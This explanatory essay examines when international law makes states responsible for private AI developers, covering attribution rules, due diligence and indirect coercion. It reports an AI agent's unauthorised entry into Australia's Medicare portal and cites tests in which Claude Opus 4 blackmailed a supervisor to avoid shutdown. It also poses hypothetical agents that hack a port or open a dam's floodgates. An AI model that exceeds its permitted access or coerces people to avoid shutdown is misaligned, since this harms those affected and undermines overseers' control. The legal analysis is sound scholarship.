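# Holding states responsible for the AI projects of private firms on their territory

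## What does it mean to hold a state responsible for a company's AI project?

In June 2026 an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) belonging to the American company OpenAI got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation. Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, took his complaint to the company's chief executive, according to the transcript of his *Press conference* (2026).

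When a state is harmed by a foreign AI system, or fears a project under way at a foreign company, it has to decide whether to press the company, its host state, or both. International lawyers have long studied the more general question of when a state is legally answerable for what private people do from its territory. Strategists have studied a related question, whether threatening a government gets it to restrain someone else. Both groups talk of holding states "responsible", but they mean different things by the word.

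### Who builds frontier AI

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the current highest level of capability. Training means adjusting the numbers inside a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, which can take months. "Compute" is the computing power that training uses.

Companies now develop nearly all notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, counted 95 notable models for 2025. Industry alone produced 87 of them, and academia alone produced one. The United States accounted for 50 models, China for 30 and South Korea for 5. Three companies, OpenAI, Google and China's Alibaba, made 42 of the 95. These figures come from a database that Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiles by hand, choosing models for technical advances, historical importance or heavy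 citation. The database does not cover every model, "notable" is a wider class than "frontier", and a model with authors in two countries can count for both.

Ownership of the hardware is even more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, with Google alone owning about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts their combined share at 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, but that estimate understates what they can use because it leaves out smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. Dror Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, which uses Epoch AI's model database up to August 2026, finds that the United States and China account for nearly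 all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. A government worried about a foreign frontier project is therefore usually worried about a company in one of two very powerful countries.

### Two addressees

In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) describes how power is split between private firms and governments. The firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Governments still have power over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs such as advanced chips, and the firms themselves.

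A foreign government that objects to a company's AI project can take its demands to the firm or to the host government, and both options have drawbacks. The firm's managers can change the project immediately, but they owe a foreign government very little unless they do business in its country, where its courts and regulators can reach them. The host government's officials can inspect, license or forbid the project, but they did not choose it and may know little about it.

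International law tends to direct complaints about a company's AI project to the state. Human rights law, for example, governs relations between citizens and governments. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal study of the duty to regulate AI, concludes that human rights law does not require private developers to take precautions, even against AI as a threat to human existence. Chesterman finds the same asymmetry in the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in 2024. In it, governments committed to making their laws on digital technology comply with international law, but asked technology companies only to respect human rights and principles.

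More than one state may be involved in a company's AI project. A developer's home state is where it is incorporated or has its headquarters, and a host state is one where the developer works or its computers run. Suppose a company is incorporated and has its offices in Canada, and trains a model on computers that it rents in Norway. Canada is the home state and Norway is a host state. Canada is also a host state while the engineers work there. If they all moved to Oslo and the company kept only a registered address in Canada, Canada would be only the home state. Norway could order the data centre to cut off the company, while Canada could act against the company and its directors.

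AI developers often don't own the computers they use. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, get almost all their compute from cloud companies. OpenAI gets it mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Renting allows a developer to use computers in another country by signing a contract. The rented machines may still be in the developer's home country, and figures on who owns the chips don't show where they are.

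### Three senses of "responsible"

The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of jurists that codifies international law, set out the general rule that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits. Article 2 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) defines such an act as an action or omission that is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution here means legally treating somebody's conduct as the act of a state. The same word is used for finding out who carried out a cyberattack, which is a separate matter.

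An AI company's conduct does not count as a state's conduct merely because the company is based there. A foreign government bringing a claim must show either that the company acted for the state or that the state failed in a duty of its own, for instance by neglecting to prevent the harm. Even grave damage does not establish responsibility by itself. If the claim succeeds, the responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct and make good the damage. Until it does, the injured state may take countermeasures, which are non-forcible acts that would otherwise be unlawful.

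Political blame has no such test. A minister can accuse another government of failing to control its AI companies, and the press and parliaments may accept the charge even if no one has identified a broken rule. The minister's government may then recall an ambassador or cut off aid. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful steps retorsion, and a state that takes them need not prove any wrong. Blame can also fall on the company instead of the state. After the Medicare intrusion, Albanese said it was up to OpenAI to explain why several such breaches had occurred (FBC News, *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing*).

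The remaining sense is strategic and does not depend on fault. A government may hold a state "responsible" by threatening it so that it will restrain the firm. The political scientists Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili studied the military version in *Triadic Coercion* (2018), which covers seventy years of Israeli policy towards states that sheltered armed groups, with comparisons to India and Turkey. They observe that governments often find such groups hard to fight and so threaten or punish the host instead. Richard English (2019), in a review with the same title, quotes their definition, under which a state "directs military threats or strikes at another state" to make that state act against a non-state actor it shelters or assists.

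The structure stays the same if the threat is a tariff or a ban on chip sales and the private actor is an AI company, but the circumstances differ a good deal. An armed group means to do harm, and its host can often see some advantage in disowning it, whereas an AI developer may be breaking no law anywhere and may be one of the most valuable companies in the country. Lessons from armed groups therefore apply better to what a government can do than to what it wants.

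The distinction between the three senses matters in practice. A state can breach a duty to prevent harm and still be a poor target for a threat, because it no longer has real control over the company. Another state can be an excellent target because it could close a laboratory within a week, even though it has broken no rule. An injured government has no right to take countermeasures against that second state. It can use only lawful pressure, and the UN Charter forbids threats of force as well as force itself.

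### Deterrence, compellence and the indirect threat

Deterrence uses a threat to prevent an act, while compellence uses a threat to make someone stop what they are doing, undo it, or do something new. People who study coercion usually consider compellence harder to achieve, because a party that yields to it has to reverse course in public, usually by a deadline. A party that yields to deterrence just goes on as before and can claim that it never intended anything else.

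South Asian Voices' *Analyzing Triadic Coercion in South Asia* refers to a large body of commentary on how India might both deter Pakistan and induce it to crack down on militants. Pakistan could satisfy the first aim by holding back, but the second requires it to send police or soldiers against people on its own soil.

A threat over a company's AI project tends towards compellence, even when it sounds like deterrence. For example, the demand "no company on your territory may train a model of this type" is deterrence when it is addressed to the company, which complies by doing nothing. It is closer to compellence when it is addressed to the host government, because if the government does nothing, the company trains the model. To comply, officials have to pass a law, issue an order or send inspectors, and they may have to do it against a popular employer. This difficulty does not arise when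 a state runs the project itself, because the state that receives the threat also decides whether the project goes ahead.

A threat against a host state is therefore indirect, because the government would suffer the punishment while the company's managers decide whether to train. In *Deterrence and Triangular Coercion*, Elli Lieberman describes the general pattern, which the literature calls indirect deterrence. A cannot influence B, so it presses C, who can. He sees an inherent weakness in this approach, since A's reliance on C suggests that A lacks either the means or the resolve to deal with B. That inference seems too quick for AI companies. A foreign government may well have means against the company, such as shutting it out of a market, and still turn to the host because only the host can lawfully enter the building and switch off the machines. Some strategists propose a regime called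 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states would threaten to sabotage the project without the host's consent.

### What an indirect threat needs

An indirect threat works only if several conditions hold, including that the host government knows and understands the red line. "Dangerous AI" is too vague to enforce, but an official could at least check compliance with a ban on training runs that exceed a stated amount of compute without outside inspection.

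The threatening state must also be able to tell whether the company has crossed the red line, or it will punish at random, and the host state must know what its own companies are doing. Industry secrecy makes both harder. Stanford HAI notes that for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, developers no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times. Outsiders can still estimate training compute from the hardware, which is one reason to define a red line by compute.

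The host must then be able to stop the company, which requires legal powers, competent officials and a company that cannot simply leave. Pearlman and Atzili found that pressure can work better on a strong host state than on a weak one because, according to Northwestern University's summary, acting against a non-state actor takes political cohesion and institutional capacity.

A host state that can control the project also needs a motive to do so. It must believe it will face a punishment that outweighs the project's value to it in revenue, prestige and military advantage. Lieberman points out that rivals often see measures short of war as ambiguous and dismiss them as bluff. A host as strong as the United States or China has more reason to doubt the threat, because it can retaliate.

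Finally, the host needs assurance that compliance will end the pressure. If it suspects a rival of using safety as a pretext to hold back its industry, it will expect more demands after it meets the first.

A small calculation shows how these conditions interact. Let *P* be the size of the punishment and *C* the cost to the host of trying to restrain the company. Let *q* be the chance of punishment if the project goes ahead, *r* the chance of punishment even if the project stops, and *s* the chance that the host's effort succeeds. If the host does nothing, it expects to lose *qP*. If it tries, it expects to lose *C* plus *P* times [*sr* + (1 − *s*)*q*]. Trying is the better choice when

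*C* < *s*(*q* − *r*)*P*.

If the punishment is 100, the cost is 20, *q* is 0.6, *r* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.9, the right-hand side is 45, so the host has good reason to act. If *s* is only 0.3, as for a government with little control over the company, the right-hand side falls to 15, and the host does better to do nothing and risk punishment. Poor intelligence and a vague red line also weaken the host's reason to act, because they lead the threatening state to miss some violations and punish some hosts that complied, which brings *q* and *r* closer together.

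No government has such numbers, and the loss to a host that regards AI as the basis of its future power may exceed any punishment that another state could credibly threaten. The formula still shows that a heavier punishment changes nothing if the host expects the same treatment whether or not it complies, because *q* then equals *r* and the right-hand side is zero.

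## When does a private company's conduct count as the act of a state?

A government that wants a legal remedy for a foreign AI company's conduct, and not only a way to press the host state, must prove that the conduct is attributable to the host and that it breached the host's international obligations. Under the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), attribution establishes only who acted, not whether the act was lawful. The claimant need not prove intent to harm unless the rule in question requires it, and a state can break some rules without causing damage. The host cannot use its own law as a defence, even if that law required the conduct.

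International law does not hold a state responsible for everything its citizens and registered companies do, though in theory it could. The Commission gives two reasons: responsibility should cover only what the state does as an organisation, and private people act on their own account. This distinction is much older than the Articles. In 1923 assassins on Greek soil killed the chairman and several members of an international commission that was marking out the border between Greece and Albania. Jurists advising the League of Nations concluded that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected reasonable measures to prevent it and to catch and try the killers.

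The Articles are not a treaty, but courts apply many of them. In December 2001 the UN General Assembly took note of them and commended them to governments, leaving open whether states would formally adopt them. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, had already described the rule on state organs as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. States can also agree on stricter rules for a particular field. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each party responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. No treaty does the same for AI, so a claimant has to show that the company's conduct falls under one of the Commission's general rules.

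### Organs and public powers

Article 4 covers state organs, which include ministries, armies, courts, provinces and town councils. The official's rank does not matter, nor does it matter whether the act is commercial. In 1999, when Arizona was about to execute a German national, Walter LaGrand, the International Court of Justice said that Arizona's governor had to comply with the international undertakings of the United States. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator in California acts for the United States. Domestic law normally determines which bodies are organs, but a government cannot avoid responsibility by denying that status to a body that acts as one.

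Article 5 extends attribution to bodies outside the government that domestic law empowers to exercise some of its authority. The International Law Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers. Its guards' use of those powers counts as an act of the state, but its ticket sales do not. Private security firms running prisons and airlines carrying out immigration checks can fall under the same rule. An AI company would too if a statute authorised it to decide visa applications, but the rule would cover only those decisions, not its training of models for other customers.

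A licence does not normally make a company's conduct attributable to the state. The Commission says that the law must specifically authorise the conduct as an exercise of public authority, and that permitting an activity as part of the general regulation of society is not enough. A company licensed to train a large model does so on its own behalf. The regulator's decision to grant the licence is an act of the state, but a claim based on that decision concerns the regulator's conduct, and the claimant would have to find an obligation that the regulator breached.

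### How much control is enough

Article 8 covers people who have no official status but act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, as long as it relates to the conduct at issue. Courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have.

The leading case arose from the war in Nicaragua in the 1980s, when the United States financed, trained and supplied the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. Nicaragua argued that this support made the United States responsible for everything the contras did, including their violations of the laws of war. The International Court of Justice rejected that argument in 1986. It held that general control over the contras was not enough, even though they depended heavily on American help, because they could have committed the violations without American involvement. Nicaragua would have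 had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations occurred. The court did hold the United States responsible for its own support of the rebels and for operations that its agents had planned and directed.

A criminal court later proposed a lower threshold. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, was tried by the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia for crimes against Bosnian Muslims and Croats in 1992. Some of the charges applied only in a war between states, so the judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army was fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia. In 1999 the Appeals Chamber ruled that "overall control" was enough for an organised armed group. The state had to help plan and supervise the group's military operations, not just fund and equip it, but did not have to order each operation. The Commission played down the conflict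 between the rulings, pointing out that the tribunal was trying an individual and deciding which rules of war applied to him.

The International Court of Justice chose its test for attribution in 2007, in Bosnia and Herzegovina's genocide case against Serbia. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. Yugoslavia, whose legal identity Serbia continued, had given those forces substantial military and financial support and had paid some of their officers. The Court found that the Bosnian Serb army did not depend on Yugoslavia so completely that it was in effect a Yugoslav state organ. It also found no proof that Yugoslavia had instructed the killers or effectively controlled the operation in which the massacre took place. It accepted that overall control might be a suitable test for classifying a war as international, but held that using it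 for attribution would stretch the link between a state's conduct and its responsibility too far.

The choice of test would matter for an AI company that works closely with a government. If officials funded a laboratory, sat on its steering committee and approved its annual research plan, their involvement might satisfy the overall control test. But it is doubtful that this test applies to companies, because the tribunal designed it for armed groups. Under the effective control test, the claimant would also need evidence about the particular training run or release that did the damage, such as an order to go ahead with it. That evidence would usually be in company and ministry files that a foreign government could not obtain.

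### Adoption after the event

Under Article 11, private conduct can become a state's own if the state later "acknowledges and adopts" it. The main example is the seizure of the United States embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The International Court of Justice found in 1980 that the militants who stormed the building had not been acting for Iran, and that Ayatollah Khomeini's later congratulations did not change that. But later in November 1979 he issued a decree keeping the embassy under occupation and its staff as hostages to put pressure on the United States, and other Iranian authorities carried it out. The Court held that from then on the occupation and the detention were acts of the Iranian state.

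Adoption has to be clear, but a state can adopt some of what a private group did and not the rest. The Commission distinguishes adoption from approval, which governments often express in international disputes without accepting responsibility. It thought that Israel might have adopted the capture of Adolf Eichmann in Buenos Aires in 1960. Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, called his captors a "volunteer group", but Israel took him and put him on trial. The Commission also thought that later adoption can resolve doubts about whether a state was directing people from the start.

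### Five kinds of AI developer

No international court appears to have ruled on whether an AI developer's conduct was attributable to a state, so any answer has to rely on analogies to cases about rebels, railways and oil companies.

A company that raises money from investors, trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it is not a state organ, holds no public powers and takes no instructions from officials about what to train. If its model damages another country, the company's conduct is not attributable to the state unless the government adopts that conduct as its own. Subsidies make little difference. The United States gave the contras far more help than a tax break for a data centre, and they still did not act on its behalf as a general matter. Safety regulations do not amount to direction either, because they set conditions for a whole industry without ordering the harmful act.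 Ministries sometimes steer firms informally, through what the Commission calls administrative guidance, and that guidance is the state's own conduct. If the guidance breached an obligation, an injured government could complain about it directly, without having to show that the company acted for the state.

If an army buys an AI model and uses it to choose targets, the soldiers and their commanders are state organs, and their decisions are state acts whoever built the software. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, which focuses on armed forces, Boutin treats the purchase as a state act as well, and argues that a government must check whether what it buys can comply with international law. Neither point makes the supplier's other business an act of the state. A ministry that pays a laboratory to break into a foreign network has given an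 instruction under Article 8, but buying ten thousand chatbot subscriptions is not an instruction to do anything harmful. Some American scholars would treat private suppliers of AI for government decisions as state actors, but their argument concerns United States domestic law, not attribution between states.

The case for attributing a private developer's conduct to the state is strongest when the government leads the project. If a laboratory's staff work inside a ministry, under its officials and on its schedule, they may be acting as a state organ, whatever their contract calls them. If the company keeps its own management but officials choose the training run and decide when to deploy the model, the training and deployment would probably fall under Article 8. Boutin concludes that the development of military AI by state organs or state-controlled entities is attributable to the state.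 This is straightforward for organs, but for a company, the state's control has to extend to the conduct in question. If the same laboratory sells a consumer app that leaks foreigners' medical records, the officials' control over the training run does not make the leak an act of the state.

State ownership alone is usually not enough to make a company's conduct the act of a state. International law generally treats companies as legally separate from their owners, even when the owner is a government. According to the legal scholar Baetens (2021), the home state is therefore in principle not responsible for the conduct of a state-owned enterprise unless a court lifts the corporate veil, which means disregarding that separation. The International Law Commission would allow this where the company is a mere device for fraud or evasion. According to the Berne Union's *State responsibility for acts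 of SOEs*, a company counts as an organ of the state only if it is highly integrated into the state's overall structure, and a controlling shareholding is not enough.

The tribunal that dealt with claims between Iran and the United States after the 1979 revolution distinguished between a state owning a company and using that ownership to direct it. In one case, a state-owned oil company's seizure of property did not count as Iran's act because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to cause the seizure. In other cases, conduct was attributable because there was evidence that the state had used its ownership or control to achieve a particular result. A government that owns 80 per cent of an AI company is therefore not responsible for a faulty model merely because it is the majority shareholder, but it may be if its representatives on the board voted to release the model in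 order to disrupt a neighbour's elections. Funding without ownership is an even weaker basis for attribution. Baetens worries that states could use companies they own to get around their obligations. This concern seems reasonable with AI companies, since a government can convey its wishes to a company it owns without a written order.

Whether a government's endorsement makes a company's conduct the state's own depends mostly on what the government does next. Politicians often praise their AI companies, and calling a firm a national champion does not amount to adopting its conduct. Suppose a company's system penetrates a foreign port's computers, and a minister calls it proof of the country's technical skill. That is closer to Khomeini's congratulations in the Tehran hostages case than to his later decree. If the government then forbids the company to withdraw and offers to restore the port's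 systems in return for a trade concession, it has adopted the intrusion as its own. Adoption settles only attribution, so the state is responsible only if the intrusion also breaches an obligation that binds it.

### When an AI agent ignores its instructions

AI agents complicate this because they can do things that nobody told them to do. The law of state responsibility assumes human conduct, and Boutin points out that the Articles and their commentary refer throughout to human beings, alone or in groups. If an agent's operator could not have influenced a result, it is hard to attribute that result to the operator. She solves the problem by looking further back, to the people who designed the system, approved it without checking that it was reliable, or decided where to deploy it.

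Under Article 7, the conduct of a state organ acting in its official capacity is attributable to the state even when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys orders. In the case that established the rule, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national named Caire, failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because they had used their position as officers. A government that launches an AI system against foreign networks can hardly escape responsibility because the system misbehaved. The cyber-law researcher Nuno Marques argues that such a government should answer for the foreseeable effects of deployment, including those that follow from poor testing or supervision, because the system's opacity often makes it impossible to reconstruct intentions.

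Article 7 applies only to organs and bodies with public powers, so it does not cover a private developer. Under Article 8, according to the Commission, a state that gives a contractor lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that the contractor will carry them out unlawfully. Attribution depends on whether the unlawful act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. If the state effectively controlled the operation, however, the conduct is attributable to it even if the contractor ignored particular instructions.

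A transport ministry might hire a laboratory to forecast traffic at foreign ports, and the laboratory's AI agent might hack into a port authority to get better data. The ministry ordered only a forecast, which points against attribution, but a claimant could argue that the intrusion was incidental to the forecast because the agent broke in to complete it. The ministry would have a stronger defence if the agent had abandoned the forecast and begun mining cryptocurrency on the port's machines. The Commission wrote the test with human contractors in mind, and it is unclear how far a court would let a state rely on an agent's disobedience if the ministry knew that agents of that type often broke rules to finish their work.

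When a commercial developer has no government client, an AI agent's disobedience does not make its conduct any more attributable to the state. A claim against the United States over the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal would need evidence that American officials ordered the operation, controlled it or later adopted it, and the agent's departure from its instructions would not show any of these. Boutin also considers treating a highly autonomous system as itself an agent of the state under Article 8, but finds the idea troubling because it implies that machines have a kind of legal or moral personality. Even then, a private company's system would be covered only if it was acting for the state. Her conclusion that AI leaves no gap in state responsibility holds for armed forces, where some commander or minister always decided to use the system, but not for a company that made the decision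 alone.

The conduct of most private laboratories will not be attributable to the host state. A claimant can still argue that the state broke a duty of its own, as the International Court of Justice found in two of the cases that shaped these rules. Iran was already responsible before Khomeini's decree because its authorities had failed to protect the embassy. The court did not attribute the Srebrenica killings to Serbia, but it found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide. Claims over private AI projects will therefore depend mainly on what the host state had a duty to prevent.

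## Must a state prevent its AI companies from harming other countries?

Iran and Serbia were held responsible for breaching treaties that oblige states to protect embassies and prevent genocide. No treaty of that kind covers commercial AI. A state harmed by a foreign AI laboratory would have to rely on a more general duty, which lawyers call due diligence. Under this duty, a state must make reasonable efforts to stop activities under its jurisdiction from seriously harming other states. International courts developed it in disputes about smelter fumes, naval mines and river pollution. They have applied it to harm caused by private companies, but do not appear to have applied it to harm caused by an AI developer.

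### How courts built the duty

In the 1920s and 1930s a private company's smelter at Trail, British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide down the Columbia River valley into Washington State, where it damaged crops and forests. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration. In 1938 the tribunal awarded the United States 78,000 dollars for damage since 1932. In 1941 it held that no country may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another country, if the case is of "serious consequence" and the evidence is clear and convincing. It also set limits on the smelter's emissions. The award is weaker as a precedent because Canada had already agreed to pay for whatever damage the tribunal found, and because the arbitrators drew much of their law from disputes between American states.

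In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Nobody could prove who had laid the mines, but in the Corfu Channel case the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949. The Court found that Albania watched that coast so closely that it must have known of the mines, and that it had warned nobody. It said that no state may knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. Albania had to pay Britain about £844,000. But the Court also found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty when its navy swept the channel for mines without permission, partly to gather evidence.

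In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina sued Uruguay over a mill that a Finnish company, Botnia, had built on Uruguay's bank of the River Uruguay, which forms part of the border between the two countries. In 2010 the International Court of Justice said that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to keep activities on its territory from significantly damaging another state's environment. A state must also assess the impact of industrial projects that might cause such damage, although the Court left the content of the assessment to each state's own law. The Court found that Uruguay had broken a river treaty by approving the mill without first informing the two countries' joint commission and negotiating with Argentina. But Argentina did not prove that the mill had caused unlawful pollution, and the Court refused to order Uruguay to dismantle it.

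The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that wrote the general rules on state responsibility, also drafted rules on prevention. Article 3 of its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) requires a state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant transboundary harm, or at least to minimise the risk of it. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles, according to *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* by Pemmaraju (2023), who was the Commission's special rapporteur for the project. The United Nations web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, listed no treaty based on the articles. Article 3 largely restates what courts had already held, but the detailed procedures in the other articles bind no state unless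 a court finds that they are customary law.

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice extended the duty to climate change, to which every country contributes. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covered only direct damage across a border, as at Trail. According to *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), a summary by the environmental law network ELAW, the Court said that a state may be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit private emitters. *A landmark climate verdict*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, adds that states owe this duty to the international community as a whole, so the worst-hit country is not the only one that can complain. The opinion does not bind states, though Slaughter and May's *ICJ Advisory Opinion on States' climate-related obligations* describes such opinions as highly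 persuasive.

### What counts as reasonable effort

Due diligence is a duty of conduct rather than result, so a state does not break the law when an accident happens on its territory if it made a proper effort to prevent one. It can also breach its procedural duties even if nobody proves any damage, as Uruguay did. Where private firms carry out the dangerous activity, the International Law Commission says that the state need not involve itself in their operations but must set up and apply a suitable regulatory system. The Commission cites the Swiss government's admission, after chemicals from the company Sandoz poisoned the Rhine in 1986, that it had not regulated the industry with due diligence.

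The duty depends on what the state knew or should have known. In the Corfu Channel case, the Court did not presume that Albania knew about the mines merely because they lay in its waters, but it was willing to infer knowledge from the circumstances, since a foreign victim can rarely get direct proof. The Commission goes further and expects a state to keep looking for activities on its territory that might cause serious harm abroad. A government that never asked the AI laboratories on its territory what they were training could hardly use its ignorance as a defence.

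The harm must also be foreseeable. The Commission asks what a properly informed observer would have recognised at the time, so a company's optimism about its product is no defence. The state does not bear the risk of consequences that such an observer could not have foreseen.

The articles cover only "significant" harm, which must be more than detectable and objectively measurable but need not be "serious". The Commission considers the size of the harm together with its probability, so the articles cover both a high chance of significant harm and a low chance of disaster. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics portal might not count as significant harm if the AI agent only read aggregate figures, but the theft of patients' records from the same system probably would.

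The standard rises with the state's capacity and with the danger. The Commission expects the care of "a good Government" and demands more of rich states with developed institutions, though poverty does not excuse a state altogether. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice listed scientific knowledge, the risk of harm and the urgency among the relevant circumstances. The United States and China, with their wealth and technical expertise, would therefore face a demanding standard for frontier AI.

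A host state cannot excuse itself by saying that its own law gave it no power to act. During the American Civil War, a private shipyard near Liverpool built the *Alabama* for the Confederacy, and the ship destroyed dozens of Northern merchant vessels. Britain argued that due diligence meant the care that governments ordinarily take in domestic matters. The arbitrators ruled against Britain in 1872, objecting that this overlooked a neutral state's duty to amend inadequate laws. The case concerned neutrality in war, but the International Law Commission relies on it for the general standard of due diligence, so a government without an AI statute would face the same objection.

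### Does the duty cover harm done by software?

The Commission's articles apply only to activities that may cause harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission wanted to keep the topic manageable and to leave out harm from monetary, social and economic policy. According to its commentary, the activity must have a physical quality that causes the harm. For example, the articles cover the risk that a weapons stockpile will blow up, but not the risk that someone will fire the weapons in a war. In a June 2001 draft, the International Law Commission (2001) had added that the harm must not flow from "an intervening policy decision". The final version omits those words but keeps the stockpile example.

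This limit excludes much of what people fear from AI. A data centre that pollutes a river shared with a neighbour is clearly covered. If a terrorist uses a model's advice to make a pathogen, the harm is physical, but the terrorist's decision comes between the model and the deaths, much as a commander's decision comes between a stockpile and its use in battle. An AI agent that opens the floodgates of a foreign dam in pursuit of some other goal looks more like the accidental explosion, but the danger comes from its instructions and network access, not from a physical property like explosiveness. A leak of medical records has no relevant physical consequences. The limit would exclude almost nothing if it were read to cover all software that runs on physical machines.

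The articles' limit to physical harm may not apply to customary law. Article 18 leaves states' other duties intact, and the Corfu Channel judgment refers to acts contrary to other states' rights without mentioning physical harm. In its climate opinion, the Court traced the environmental duty back to a general "no harm" principle and cited Corfu Channel. The best legal argument for a duty covering AI therefore starts from Corfu Channel rather than the Trail Smelter arbitration. The injured state would still have to show that the AI system did something contrary to its rights, such as interfering with government systems. Losses to a private firm there might not be enough.

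Governments have already argued about this over hacking. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a restatement of the law by experts invited by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, treats due diligence as binding. Under its Rule 6, a state must not allow its territory to be used for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. In the experts' view, a state must take feasible steps to end a particular operation once it knows, or should know, about it, but need not monitor its networks or take general preventive measures. That would oblige a government to act against an AI agent that was attacking a foreign hospital, but not to license the agent's developer beforehand.

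Governments disagree even about that limited rule. The Netherlands, Finland, Germany and Japan have said that due diligence is legally binding in cyberspace. Britain, New Zealand and Israel doubt that a binding rule for cyberspace exists. They point out that in 2015 UN member states agreed only on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. In 2021 the United States told the UN that it had not found the state practice needed to show that due diligence was a general legal obligation.

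The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. If the Corfu Channel principle is general, it covers new technologies unless states exempt them, just as it covered mines without proof of a special custom. If each field needs its own custom, the voluntary norm suggests that states have chosen not to create one for cyberspace. The general reading seems stronger where a government knowingly tolerates an attack. It gives less support to a duty to license AI developers in advance, since the best authorities for that duty concern pollution. The American position matters a lot in practice because the United States hosts many of the leading developers.

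*Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article by the non-profit Partnership on AI, says that international law "arguably" obliges states to take care when they allow companies to develop or deploy AI agents on their territory. The duty would cover harm from both malfunction and misuse, and would protect companies and individuals abroad as well as governments. But the article warns that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, and AI agents may behave unpredictably.

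This difficulty is real but shrinking. Nobody can predict which system an agent will break into, or when. But the legal test is about risk, and a properly informed observer can foresee a kind of accident without foreseeing the particular one. The Partnership on AI itself cites tests in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor to avoid being shut down. After reports like that, and after the Medicare intrusion, a host government would find it hard to call unauthorised access by an AI agent unforeseeable. It could more plausibly say that of entirely new kinds of behaviour.

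### The argument from the right to life

Some scholars rely on human rights law instead. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that states already have an obligation to regulate AI, based on the precautionary principle and their duty to take positive steps to protect the right to life. It starts from the premise that experts disagree about how likely AI is to destroy humanity but generally accept that the risk is not zero. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious and irreversible harm. The paper treats this as a general principle of international law that covers any existential risk, not only environmental ones.

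A human rights approach has a clear advantage over the pollution cases because it does not depend on harm crossing a border. A system that could kill everyone threatens the host state's own residents, to whom the state owes human rights duties on any view. The duty is harder to establish for a disaster that would strike only people abroad. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that states must also deal with companies whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the lives of people abroad. But the United States reads the treaty as applying only inside its own territory, and China has signed but not ratified it.

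The weakest step is the use of the precautionary principle. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* acknowledges that lawyers still debate its exact scope. The Commission treats precaution as one of the things that due diligence may involve, and in the climate opinion, by ELAW's account, it served as a guide to interpreting other obligations. Neither the Commission nor the opinion recognizes a free-standing duty to regulate every technology with a small chance of catastrophe. "Not zero" is also too low a threshold, because a great many technologies would meet it. The Commission's "low probability" of disaster is more usable, although experts would still disagree about whether AI meets it.

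The climate opinion supports the argument because the Court accepted that human rights law obliges states to protect the climate system from a global problem caused largely by private activity. But the Court set a stringent standard because the best available science showed that the risks grow with every increment of warming, and there is no comparable scientific agreement about human extinction from AI. The UN's new 40-member scientific panel on AI, which has a mandate to assess the evidence, might eventually supply something closer to it.

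Even if the obligation exists, a state would have wide discretion over how to meet it. A government with a testing institute and some reporting rules could say it was regulating the risk, and a court would be reluctant to design a better system. The argument would be most useful against a government that had done nothing.

### What a careful host state would do

The Commission's articles give the most detailed account of what prevention involves. They may not apply to AI directly, but a court looking for a standard would probably consult them. They begin with prior authorisation, which means a state must require its permission for any activity that carries the relevant risk, including one already under way, and for any major change to such an activity. One of the Commission's examples of a major change is the large-scale use of new technology in an existing activity. An AI developer with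 permission to train a model might therefore need fresh approval before letting the model run code on the open internet. If the developer broke the terms of its permission, the state would have to act and, if necessary, withdraw it.

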